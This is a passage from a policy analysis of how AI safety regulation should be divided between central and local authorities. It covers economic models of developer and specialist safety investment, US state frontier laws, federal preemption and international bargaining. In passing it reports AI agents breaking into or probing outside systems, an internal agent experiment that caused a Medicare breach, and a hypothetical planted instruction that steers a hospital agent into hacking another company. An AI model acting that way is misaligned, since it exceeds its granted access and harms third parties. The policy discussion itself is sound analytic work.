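|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Product must reach 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.538 | 0.048 |
| Model must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| Model must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

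A rule on the product alone backfires if it requires a safety level between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by cutting back. Above 0.50, the rule makes the product safer, and the specialist pays the whole cost up to 0.75. Beyond that, the specialist would make a loss on its own, so the developer has to help again to keep it in the market.

The last row of the table shows a rule that benefits everyone. Each company receives only half the revenue from its safety work, so without regulation each does too little. Each could promise the other to do more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had invested. A rule that binds both makes the promises believable, doubles safety and raises both companies' profits.

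Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires whenever costs are quadratic, as in the example, and both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. This requires that improving one doesn't make the other too expensive. If the market rewarded only performance, safety would start at zero and couldn't fall. The theorem as printed places the harmful minimum just below the developer's own contribution. In the example, that contribution is 0.25, and a minimum just below it would have no effect. The explanation of the proof makes more sense if the minimum is just below the finished product's safety level.

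In other simulations, the companies learned of the rule, negotiated how to divide the revenue, and then invested. Some rules still backfired under each of three bargaining methods.

### What this means for local rules on use

The result does not necessarily rule out leaving use to local regulators, because one small jurisdiction is unlikely to change how a developer builds a model for the whole world. The example can be extended to many jurisdictions, though this is an inference. The extension assumes that one model serves them all and that each specialist's costs and revenue are proportional to the size of its market. A minimum of 0.40 for finished products then backfires only if it covers more than 80% of the developer's market. A minimum of 0.45 backfires if it covers more than 40%, because the developer loses less by letting regulated products fall to that level.

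When many jurisdictions adopt the same weak rule, product safety can fall most in those without one. If slightly more than 80% of the market requires a safety level of 0.40, the developer cuts its own safety investment from 0.25 to about 0.05. Product safety then falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in the regulated jurisdictions and to about 0.30 elsewhere. A rule that seems to concern only local use can therefore affect other jurisdictions through the model.

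A central rule on the model can prevent this if it is strong enough. If the developer must supply at least 0.25, a local minimum of 0.40 does no harm, because the specialist still adds its own 0.25. If the central rule required only 0.10, the developer would cut back to that level and the product would still end up at 0.40. The centre therefore has a reason to regulate developers even where the harm is local.

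The EU began with rules for models and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, so it is regulating models as well as their use. But the strictest rules for models concern systemic risks, such as help with weapons. They may do little to make the developer reduce dosing mistakes, so the high-risk requirements could still encourage the developer to leave that work to specialists.

No one has shown that developers behave this way, and the model's example is only an illustration. The model treats safety as a single quantity that each company can only increase. In practice, a developer can't leave all safety work to specialists, because some dangers, such as weapons knowledge, are hard to remove later.

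### Models with competition and later bargaining

A newer model, in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), shows no backfiring. In it, one developer supplies several competing companies. The developer invests in safety first and then bargains with each company over the fee for using its AI model. The companies add their own safety training and decide how much to produce. Accidents cost the companies money, and safety training makes accidents rarer.

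In this model, each company has a target for total safety training and provides whatever the developer doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 100 units. If the developer supplies 30, each company adds 70. A rule that requires a total of 80 changes nothing, while a rule that requires 120 raises the total to 120. The developer never responds to a rule on the companies by investing less.

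Tsoy says the difference arises because the earlier model uses simple quadratic costs and does not model competition or bargaining directly. The order of events seems especially important, though this is an inference. In the earlier model, the companies fix their revenue shares before anyone invests, so the developer earns nothing extra for saving the specialist work. In Tsoy's model, they agree on the fee after the developer has invested, so the developer can earn a higher fee by making its AI safer.

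| Question | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| When do the companies agree on payment? | Before the developer invests | After the developer invests |
| What does a weak rule on the specialist do? | It can reduce safety | Nothing |
| What does a modest rule on the developer do? | It raises safety if it requires more than the developer would do anyway | It may only move work from the specialists to the developer |
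| What can go wrong if rules are very strict? | A company drops out | Companies may not adopt the model, or the developer may leave |

The likely effect of a local rule therefore depends on contracts. If hospital software companies pay the same price for access whatever the model's quality, the developer has more reason to leave safety to them. If they can pay more for a safer model, a weak local rule is less dangerous.

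Tsoy's results also give some support to rules or subsidies for developers. Competition generally leads the companies that build on the model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its safety work helps all of them but earns it only part of the benefit in fees. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. It applies better to a chatbot that gives customers bad advice than to a model that helps someone build a weapon.

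Other policies can affect quality through the supply chain. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two competing companies that fine-tune a developer's model by training it further on their own data. When policies intensify price competition, the companies earn less from each sale and have less reason to pay for fine-tuning. These policies benefit consumers only if computing or preparing the data is expensive. Subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low, while policies that promote competition on quality always help.

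Qian and colleagues measure consumer benefit, not safety. But if fine-tuning on local clinical notes reduces dosing errors, a policy that pushes A's software companies to cut prices could make their products less reliable. A's regulator would have to consider competition policy as well as its safety rules.

### Fine-tuned models and agents

The main objection to dividing authority by stage is that the line between a model and its use is unclear. Hacker and colleagues note that fine-tuning increasingly blurs the difference between developers and deployers. For example, a hospital software company that retrains someone else's model on clinical notes is both using the model and making a new version of it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that fine-tuning for performance can weaken a model's safeguards, especially when its weights are open, but their theoretical model does not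 include this effect.

One reply is to make anyone who substantially changes a model responsible for it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use computing power as a rough test. A company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold would be about 3 × 10^24, far more than a hospital software company is likely to use.

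A threshold based on computing power spares small companies from duties meant for large developers, but computing power is a poor measure of danger if a little extra training can remove a safeguard. A company in country A might accidentally weaken the model's refusals to help with weapons. The national authority would then supervise the product, although the central authority has the expertise to recognise the problem. A better test might be whether the company has changed a safeguard that the central approval depended on.

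An agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions that users give it. An agent that can only draft a clinical note is less dangerous than one that can order drugs or send money, even if both use the same model. A central tester can't try every combination of tools, and a local regulator may not know how the model would use them.

The EU assigns supervision partly according to who built the system. The AI Office supervises an agent that a developer builds on its own model, so one authority can examine both. The rule also covers related companies, so a developer can't change its supervisor by moving the agent to a subsidiary. But if an independent company builds a nearly identical agent on the same model, a national authority supervises it. The Omnibus also lists "Agentic AI" among the types of system that outside assessors may apply to certify, which suggests that legislators regard agents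 as systems rather than models.

Neither stage clearly covers an internal experiment like the OpenAI one that led to the Medicare breach. Local rules on use would not have applied to it, and a central rule that applied only after a model's release would have come too late. *Certified Safe* proposes supervision from before training until after release, partly because companies could deploy dangerous models internally without approval. Such supervision could cover an experiment like OpenAI's if developers also had to control what their agents could reach during tests.

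Agents also weaken the assumption that harm from use stays local. Suppose a hospital in A lets an agent contact suppliers, and a planted instruction leads the agent to break into a company's computers in B. A's regulator sets the rule, but people in B suffer the harm. If such cases raised local bias at the use stage from 0.1 to 0.3, local rules would do slightly worse than a uniform rule. This suggests that the centre should set at least some rules for agents that can act on outside systems, while local regulators could still govern agents that work only inside a hospital's own records.

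## State experiments and federal preemption in the United States

In the models so far, someone knows or can estimate the best standard for each place. That may not be true of frontier AI. Regulators do not yet know, for example, whether outside auditors find dangers that a developer's own testers miss. If one state requires audits and another does not, both may find out. This argument for local authority holds even where local regulators know no more than the centre.

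US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave the case for state experiments its best-known form in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". According to Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, people have since used his remark in Supreme Court cases to defend state control of matters as different as medical marijuana and jury trials. But Callander and Harstad (2012), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, point out that the argument assumes that states will not leave the experimenting to one another and that what one state learns is useful to the rest.

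### Why states may run the wrong trials

A state that tries a new rule bears the burden of the trial, while every other state can learn from the result. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the others, which economists call free-riding. In the published version of their model, Callander and Harstad (2015) let each state choose both whether to try a rule and which one. The states together would gain most by trying similar rules, because each could then adopt the others' successes. Left to themselves, they instead choose rules that suit the other states badly, so that those states cannot rely on copying them and have to run their own trials.

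In an example with invented numbers, rules run from 0 (loosest) to 10 (strictest). State A prefers a rule at 6 and state B prefers a rule at 4. Either state can try a rule. It loses 6.75 points by doing so, and each trial has an even chance of showing that the rule works. A working rule gives a state 20 points, minus the square of the distance between the rule and the state's preferred level. A state without a working rule of its own can copy the other's.

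If A tries a rule at 6, B expects 8 points from waiting for the result and only 7.25 from also trying a rule at 4. B therefore waits, and A, which pays for the only trial, expects 3.25. A can prevent this by making its rule less attractive to B. If A tries a rule at 7 and B tries one at 3, each expects 5.5 points from running its own trial and no more from waiting, so both can go ahead. But each has moved away from its favourite rule and gets less from the other's success. Each would expect 7.25 if they could trust each other to try their favourite rules.

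Callander and Harstad propose that the centre make the rules uniform only after the states have experimented. Suppose the centre waits for both trials and then imposes a working rule on both states. If both rules work, it picks the one nearer the middle, or tosses a coin. This creates a tournament that an extreme rule is likely to lose, so both states try rules at 5. The winner must also receive a prize, because otherwise each state would still rather wait. In this example a prize of 6 points is enough. It might be a federal grant, or the advantage of having officials and companies who already know the national rule.

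| Arrangement | Rules tried | Average payoff per state |
|---|---|---|
| States choose for themselves | 7 and 3 | 5.5 |
| The centre tries one rule and the states split the cost | 5 | 6.1 |
| Both states run trials, then the centre imposes a working rule | 5 and 5 | 7.5, not counting the prize |
| Best possible | 5.3 and 4.7 | 7.6 |

Two rules with a strictness of 5 can differ in design, so one may work where the other fails. The third arrangement therefore does better than a single national rule. It also does better than free state choice, because both states can use whatever works. A centre that ran both trials itself would do as well, but it could not run them while holding every state to one uniform standard.

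The example is much simpler than the original model, which shows that the tournament can increase the incentive to experiment, but not that it always will. An earlier version, Callander and Harstad's *Incentives to Experiment in Federal Systems*, also concluded that partial centralisation is best, with the states in control at the start. The centre does not need to be sophisticated. Callander described it to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) as a "clumsy central government" that cannot dictate much but can push the states in the same direction.

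### What the state laws require

Three states have laws aimed at frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025), the California law applies to anyone who trains a model with enough computing power but requires more detailed disclosures from companies with revenue above $500 million.

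California enacted SB 813 in September 2026. It sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI models and systems. A California State Senate press release calls it the first such law in the country, but CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut had recently enacted the same kind of scheme. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

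| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Outside audits | Penalties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, report incidents in 15 days (24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent), protect whistleblowers | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Up to $1 million per violation | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
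| New York RAISE Act | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds | Similar, but with incident reports in 72 hours (24 if death or serious injury is imminent) and no whistleblower protection | Optional, with the same disclosure | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of covered models and their outside evaluators | Similar to SB 53, with the same reporting deadlines | Required | Can fall on evaluators as well as developers | Approved in 2026 |
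| California SB 813 | Organisations that verify AI models and systems | Show expertise and use credible methods | Voluntary for developers | None for developers who stay out | Signed September 2026, in force from January 2027 |

None of the duties on developers depends on conditions in the state that imposes them. A developer doesn't have to test its model in the languages spoken in New York's hospitals or against the software that Illinois's power companies run. The laws address the same harms, such as weapons and large cyberattacks, and define catastrophe the same way. They also apply to the same few companies. The three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations in May 2026 came from two developers, OpenAI and xAI.

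These laws are therefore poor examples of regulators using local knowledge. Many of the developers and their staff are in California, which helps the state understand the industry but not the risk to its own residents. The state laws that respond to local conditions mostly concern how AI is used. Colorado, for instance, placed a duty of care on companies that use AI to make important decisions about people, and Utah requires many chatbots to identify themselves as machines.

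### Whether the states are running experiments

The frontier laws have also become more alike. CSIS tracked the bills and found that they tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they moved through the legislatures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and no later bill in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan included that requirement. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York also dropped mandatory outside evaluation, along with a duty not to release a model that posed too great a risk. After California passed a lighter law, New York and Massachusetts quickly changed their bills to be more like it.

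Callander and Harstad's model predicts that states acting alone would diverge instead. Their tournament could explain the similarity if state legislators expect Congress to choose a national rule and want it to resemble theirs. A simpler explanation, from CSIS, is that the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped write all these laws, and industry opposed the same provisions everywhere. Copying another state's bill also saves a lot of work. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but if CSIS is right, the states have mainly tested what the industry would accept. No state has put a shutdown requirement into force, so the states haven't tested whether one would make anyone safer.

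Regulators could still learn something from the remaining differences, such as Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation. But they can't compare the three states to see which is safest, because a developer offers the same model in all of them. If an evaluator in Illinois finds a fault and the developer fixes it, Californians get the fix too.

The harms are also too rare for states to measure a rule's effect by counting them. Suppose mandatory audits halve the probability of a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.5%. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 90% without audits and 95% with them, so such a decade would be almost no evidence of whether the audits worked. Rules on use are much easier to study. Suppose a doctor's check halves wrong doses from 2 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 1,000. If one state requires the check and another doesn't, and each treats 20,000 patients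 with the tool, the first should see about 20 wrong doses and the second about 40, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

For rules on models, the useful results are therefore likely to come from within a state's own programme. Illinois could compare what evaluators find with what the developer reported about the same model, and record how long each evaluation takes and what it costs. Congress could use these findings even if no catastrophe happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommends "evidence-generating policy" of this kind. It also supports systems for reporting harm that appears after release.

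Some states have begun to share what they learn. Virginia's governor has told the state's AI task force to ask companies for the confidential reports they give other regulators, including New York's under the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Office, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). In the model's terms, Virginia is free-riding, but New York loses nothing when a developer sends Virginia the same report, and the developer doesn't have to write another. Free-riding does harm only when it stops someone from running a trial, which has not happened here.

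A more serious difficulty is that Brandeis described state experiments "without risk to the rest of the country", and some AI experiments would not meet that condition. A state that tries weaker protection of model weights endangers everyone, while one that tries stricter tests endangers no one else, though it may impose costs on outside developers and their customers. This favours a common minimum standard for risks that cross state lines, with states free to experiment with stricter rules.

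### How the federal government has tried to limit state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and several of its members have tried to do so since 2025.

The first proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Senator Ted Cruz put forward in a budget bill. According to Butler's *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), it would have taken federal funding from states that enforced AI rules. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, attached to the annual defence bill, also failed.

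President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to fight state AI rules in court. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order also denied some federal broadband money to states whose rules were "onerous". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) notes that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. The order can only direct federal agencies to sue, withhold money or interpret existing law.

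The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department had still not finished its list of onerous state laws, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado had by then replaced its law with a weaker, notice-based one, after the Justice Department and xAI sued but before any court ruled. If the lawsuits contributed to that decision, federal pressure can end a state's experiment even without preemption.

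In March 2026 the White House proposed to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the proposal, states could still keep general laws that protect children and consumers, decide where data centres go and choose their own AI tools.

The first detailed bill came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models, while still letting them regulate how models are used. The draft also placed federal duties on the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these developers would have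 to hire licensed auditors every six months and could pay up to $1 million a day for each violation. These duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Much of the draft federal AI bill came from the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who saw elements of the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois in the draft. The draft's deadlines for reporting incidents are the same as California's. The draft was later split into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. It limits preemption to risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

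### The voluntary accord and the autumn of 2026

In September 2026, AI companies disclosed more cases in which their agents had broken into or probed outside systems, and demand for binding rules grew. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate that month.

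The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits each company to four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models during training and deployment, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
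3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company repairs any faults.

The outside check goes further than SB 53, which leaves audits optional, but no authority can enforce it. The document specifies no penalties, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described it as "grading each other's homework" and thought this better than each company marking only its own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The text leaves open whether the four steps will later become law. Because the accord is not a law, it does not preempt any state rules.

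Earlier promises give some reason to doubt voluntary commitments. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and CSIS cites a later rating of developers' risk management in which the best company scored 34%. Voluntary restraint has worked at least once, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release. But CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have decided differently.

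In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Three federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would preempt some state laws, including SB 53. Politico obtained the text, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal court to block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Safety campaigners said this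 was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic replied that it would revise the preemption clause and reconsider the thresholds.

### A minimum, a ceiling or no standard

People on both sides of the debate use "preemption" for proposals that would have very different effects. A federal minimum displaces only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling displaces only stricter ones. Congress can also displace state rules without setting a standard of its own, which leaves developers subject only to general law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence.

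| Proposal | Binding federal duties on developers? | Could a state set stricter rules for models? | Closest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | No | No, or it would lose federal money | Preemption with no standard |
| Executive Order 14365 | No | Yes, but it could face a lawsuit or lose broadband money | Pressure on states, with no standard |
| June 2026 draft | Yes | No, for three years | Uniform standard |
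| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Yes | Not by adding new duties in three areas | Nearly uniform standard |
| Anthropic's draft of October 2026 | Yes | Not where it displaced state law | Uniform standard for what it covers |
| Trahan's revision of November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Common minimum |
| White House accord | No | Yes | Voluntary promises, with state law unchanged |

The squared-error model gives a rough estimate of the loss that having no standard could cause, though applying it here is an inference. If 0 means no rule and the best standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, having no rule anywhere causes an average loss of 0.333, four times the loss from the best uniform standard. It is also worse than leaving the choice to lax local regulators, since a rule that is too weak is still closer to the right level than no rule. Removing state rules without replacing them makes sense only if the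 states are so strict that their rules do more harm than the dangers they address.

Under a federal minimum, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose Congress required developers to undergo outside audits and to report incidents within 15 days. New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours but does not require audits. If a court compared the laws provision by provision, New York could keep its deadline, and developers would also have to meet the federal audit rule. If the court compared the laws as a whole, the result would depend on how the judge weighed faster reporting against outside audits. Developers could spend years in court before they knew which rules applied.

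### The case for preemption

Supporters of federal preemption most commonly argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive. Keith reports that at a debate on 1 December, the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers said that states could define AI products differently and that small businesses would suffer most. He cited online safety laws, some of which make companies verify users' ages while restricting the information they need to do it. The California report also describes harmonisation across jurisdictions as critical to reducing the burden on developers.

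Schruers offered no figures, and neither side has measured the cost of complying with several frontier laws. Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. If each state's law cost a developer $1 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, three laws would cost the smallest company that owes the full duties 0.6% of its revenue, and fifty would cost it 10%. The present cost is probably bearable, because the laws are few and similar. The dispute is mainly about what would happen if many more states passed conflicting laws.

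A better argument for federal preemption is that state rules affect people in other states. When California regulates a model, people in Ohio who use the same model are affected by any delay and benefit from any improvement, but they cannot vote in California. A federal legislature answers to voters in both states. This argument applies especially to the most dangerous capabilities. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who opposed broad preemption at the debate, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

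The federal government also has expertise that states lack. CSIS reports that the federal testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. The June draft would have given the centre $100 million a year. A state evaluator would struggle to match the centre's access to secret knowledge about weapons. But a federal evaluator can share its conclusions with the states, as in the earlier example of published test results, so its expertise is a stronger reason to centralise testing than to forbid state rules.

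Supporters add that preemption does not have to weaken protection. The June draft required audits that California and New York do not, and it would have protected people in the many states that have no frontier law. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that waiting makes preemption harder, because more states adopt different laws in the meantime.

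### The case against preemption

Opponents answer that the states have acted and Congress has not. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from the package Obernolte and Trahan began had cleared a House committee by September 2026, but none had reached the House floor. A promise to replace state rules with better federal ones does little good if Congress passes only the part that removes the state rules. Federal rules may also become outdated. The June draft would have barred states for three years from responding to new methods of building models, and Fiefia said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a similar period in the FRONTIER Act.

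The argument that states know more about local risk is weaker against recent bills than against the moratorium. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act leave states free to regulate how AI is used, where they are most likely to know more than the federal government. A state could still require doctors to check doses. It could also enforce its general consumer law. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general tried to do this in October, when they accused OpenAI of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. The courts have not decided those cases.

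The states' remaining authority over AI would depend on how courts interpret the word "developer". If a court applied it to a company that retrains a model on clinical notes, a federal law meant to free companies such as OpenAI from conflicting rules could also prevent a state from regulating the software its hospitals use.

Preemption would also end state experiments that have barely begun. California's SB 53 had been in force for five months when the June draft appeared, and the RAISE Act and SB 813 had not started to apply by the beginning of December. Congress would be choosing among state laws with little evidence of what they had achieved. In Callander and Harstad's remedy, the states experiment first and the central government then picks a rule that works. A three-year freeze reverses this order by imposing a common rule first and giving the states their freedom back afterwards.

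That objection matters only if Congress would have learned something from the trials. It probably would learn from state trials of outside audits within a year or two, and it could let Illinois go ahead while setting minimum duties for everyone. A few more years of state trials on the security of model weights would reveal little and could leave a gap that affects the whole country.

### The position in December 2026

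As of early December 2026, no federal statute had preempted the state frontier laws. In the November elections, Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act as a common minimum. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

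The new majorities are too small to pass such a bill alone. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A common minimum therefore needs some Republican support, and a ceiling needs Democrats who would accept weaker rules than California's. At the December debate, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect a bill to become law in that time.

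The states are likely to move sooner. Fiefia plans to bring back a Utah bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The same elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments, and many candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. If those states copy the existing frontier laws, developers will face little extra cost, but Congress will learn little from the new laws. Audit rules that differ between states would cost developers more, but Congress could learn from them which kind of audit to require.

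## Agreement between sovereign states

A country can refuse to sign a treaty it dislikes, whereas an American state has to obey federal standards. No centre can set a minimum for sovereign countries, announce limits that reward honest reports or overrule a veto. Each country has to consent, so each can hold out for better terms. In Ulph's model, a state misreports its local risk to get a better rule from the centre. A sovereign country can instead hide how much it wants an agreement so that the others offer it more.

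Agreement is hard to reach even when no country hides anything. In *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, Harstad (2024) considers a joint project that goes ahead only if every country gains from it. Suppose each country has an 80% chance of gaining from a proposed AI standard, independently of the others, and nobody compensates the losers. Two countries would then both agree 64% of the time, ten would all agree 11% of the time, and twenty about 1%. If the average country gains, adding countries raises the total benefit but lowers the chance of agreement.

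### Delay as a bargaining tool

Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, studies two countries negotiating over policies that affect them both, such as how strictly each makes its AI developers protect model weights. Both would gain from some agreement, but each would like the other to carry most of the burden. Each country hides how much the agreement is worth to it, so the other can only guess.

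A country that gains little from an agreement loses little by waiting for it. Waiting is therefore evidence of reluctance, and the other side responds by offering better terms. Claiming to be reluctant is not enough, because an eager country could claim the same. The delay has to be long enough that an eager country would rather accept worse terms immediately. Both countries go without the agreement during the delay.

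How long two countries delay an agreement depends on what they can negotiate. If their duties can differ, the agreement can fit local conditions, but a country can win lighter duties by seeming reluctant. If both must adopt the same policy, they gain less by holding out. A uniform policy can therefore be better for both countries, even though it fits each of them less well.

A small example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. It is much simpler than Harstad's model, because only country B has private information and the two countries fix the uniform standard before they talk. Strict safeguards are equally likely to be a light or a heavy burden for B, and only B knows which. The table gives each country's gain compared with no agreement.

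| Agreement | A's gain | B's gain if its costs are low | B's gain if its costs are high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties for B than for A | 10 | 6 | −2 |
| The same duties for both | 7.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Lighter duties for B than for A | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If A knew B's costs, they would agree on heavier duties for a low-cost B and lighter duties for a high-cost B. The two countries together would gain 13 points on average, compared with 12.5 if both had the same duties.

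But A doesn't know whether B's costs are high or low, and a low-cost B that passes for a high-cost one gains 10 points instead of 6. To prove that its costs are high, B has to wait until the agreement has lost 40% of its value. A low-cost B would then get only 6 points by waiting, the same as it would get immediately by accepting the heavier duties. A high-cost B still prefers to wait, because it gains 3 points that way and would lose 2 under the heavier duties. Tailoring the duties adds half a point to the average total gain, but the delay reduces it by 2, to 11, so the uniform standard is better.

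A could avoid the delay by offering B the lighter duties immediately, which would gain A 5 points for certain. It holds out because it expects to gain 6.5 points if it lets a reluctant B wait.

### When a uniform agreement is better

The best choice depends on the size of the spillover, the differences between the countries and the expected value of the agreement, according to Harstad's *Organizing Cooperation* (2003), which contains an early version of the model. The example can show how some changes affect the result.

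Tailored duties work better when local differences are large. Suppose a high-cost B would lose 3 points under the same duties as A instead of gaining 2. B would refuse to sign, and the average total gain from the uniform standard would fall to 7.75, below the 11 from tailored duties with delay. Ulph likewise found that a uniform limit can be unacceptable to one of two states if they differ too much.

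Private information favours the uniform standard only if A is seriously unsure about B's costs. If A is 90% certain that B's costs are low, tailored duties bring 15.0 points on average and uniform duties 14.9, because B rarely needs to wait. If A knew B's costs, nobody would need to wait.

The countries also have to commit to a uniform standard before they know their costs. Once B knows its costs are high, it would rather wait for lighter duties, which give it 3 points, than accept a uniform standard, which gives it 2. Before it knows its costs, it expects 5 points from the uniform standard and only 4.5 from tailored duties. Harstad argues that countries need to make this commitment before they negotiate, and that political integration makes it easier. Oates simply assumed that a federation would choose uniform rules, and Harstad's argument gives another reason why it might. A federation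 may know enough to vary its rules but still prefer not to reopen the argument over who gets the lighter ones.

Side payments, in money or in concessions on another subject, can make delay better or worse. Suppose A offers 2 points of compensation to a B with high costs. A low-cost B now gains 12 points if it pretends to have high costs. To deter this, the delay must be long enough to lose half the agreement's value instead of 40%. The average total gain falls from 11 to 10.5.

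However, Harstad points out that countries can also reveal their preferences by which of them offers to pay. In the example, B could pay A 4 points for lighter duties. A low-cost B would gain nothing from this offer, so A could believe without any delay that B's costs are high. But a high-cost B keeps only 1 point if it pays and 3 if it waits, so it may still wait.

Compensation can also change whom a country sends to negotiate. In Harstad's 2024 account, a negotiator who values the agreement less receives more compensation, so voters have a reason to choose someone more reluctant than themselves. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 points to the average country, minus an amount that is the same for every country and could be anywhere from −6 to 6. Negotiators who share their voters' views would approve it 83% of the time. By Harstad's formula, the chance of approval falls to 42% when two countries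 choose their negotiators strategically, and to 8% when ten do. Voters lose this incentive if all countries must adopt the same policy and no country compensates another, because a negotiator can then only accept or reject the agreement.

### What changes when AI develops quickly

The example suggests that faster progress in AI does not necessarily strengthen the case for a uniform rule, though applying it to AI is an inference. A few months' delay could leave a dangerous capability without any common safeguard, but when each month of delay does more damage, B can prove the same thing with a shorter wait. If the agreement loses 5% of its remaining value each month, a high-cost B has to wait about ten months to be convincing, while at 10% a month five months are enough. In both cases the delay destroys about 40% of the value.

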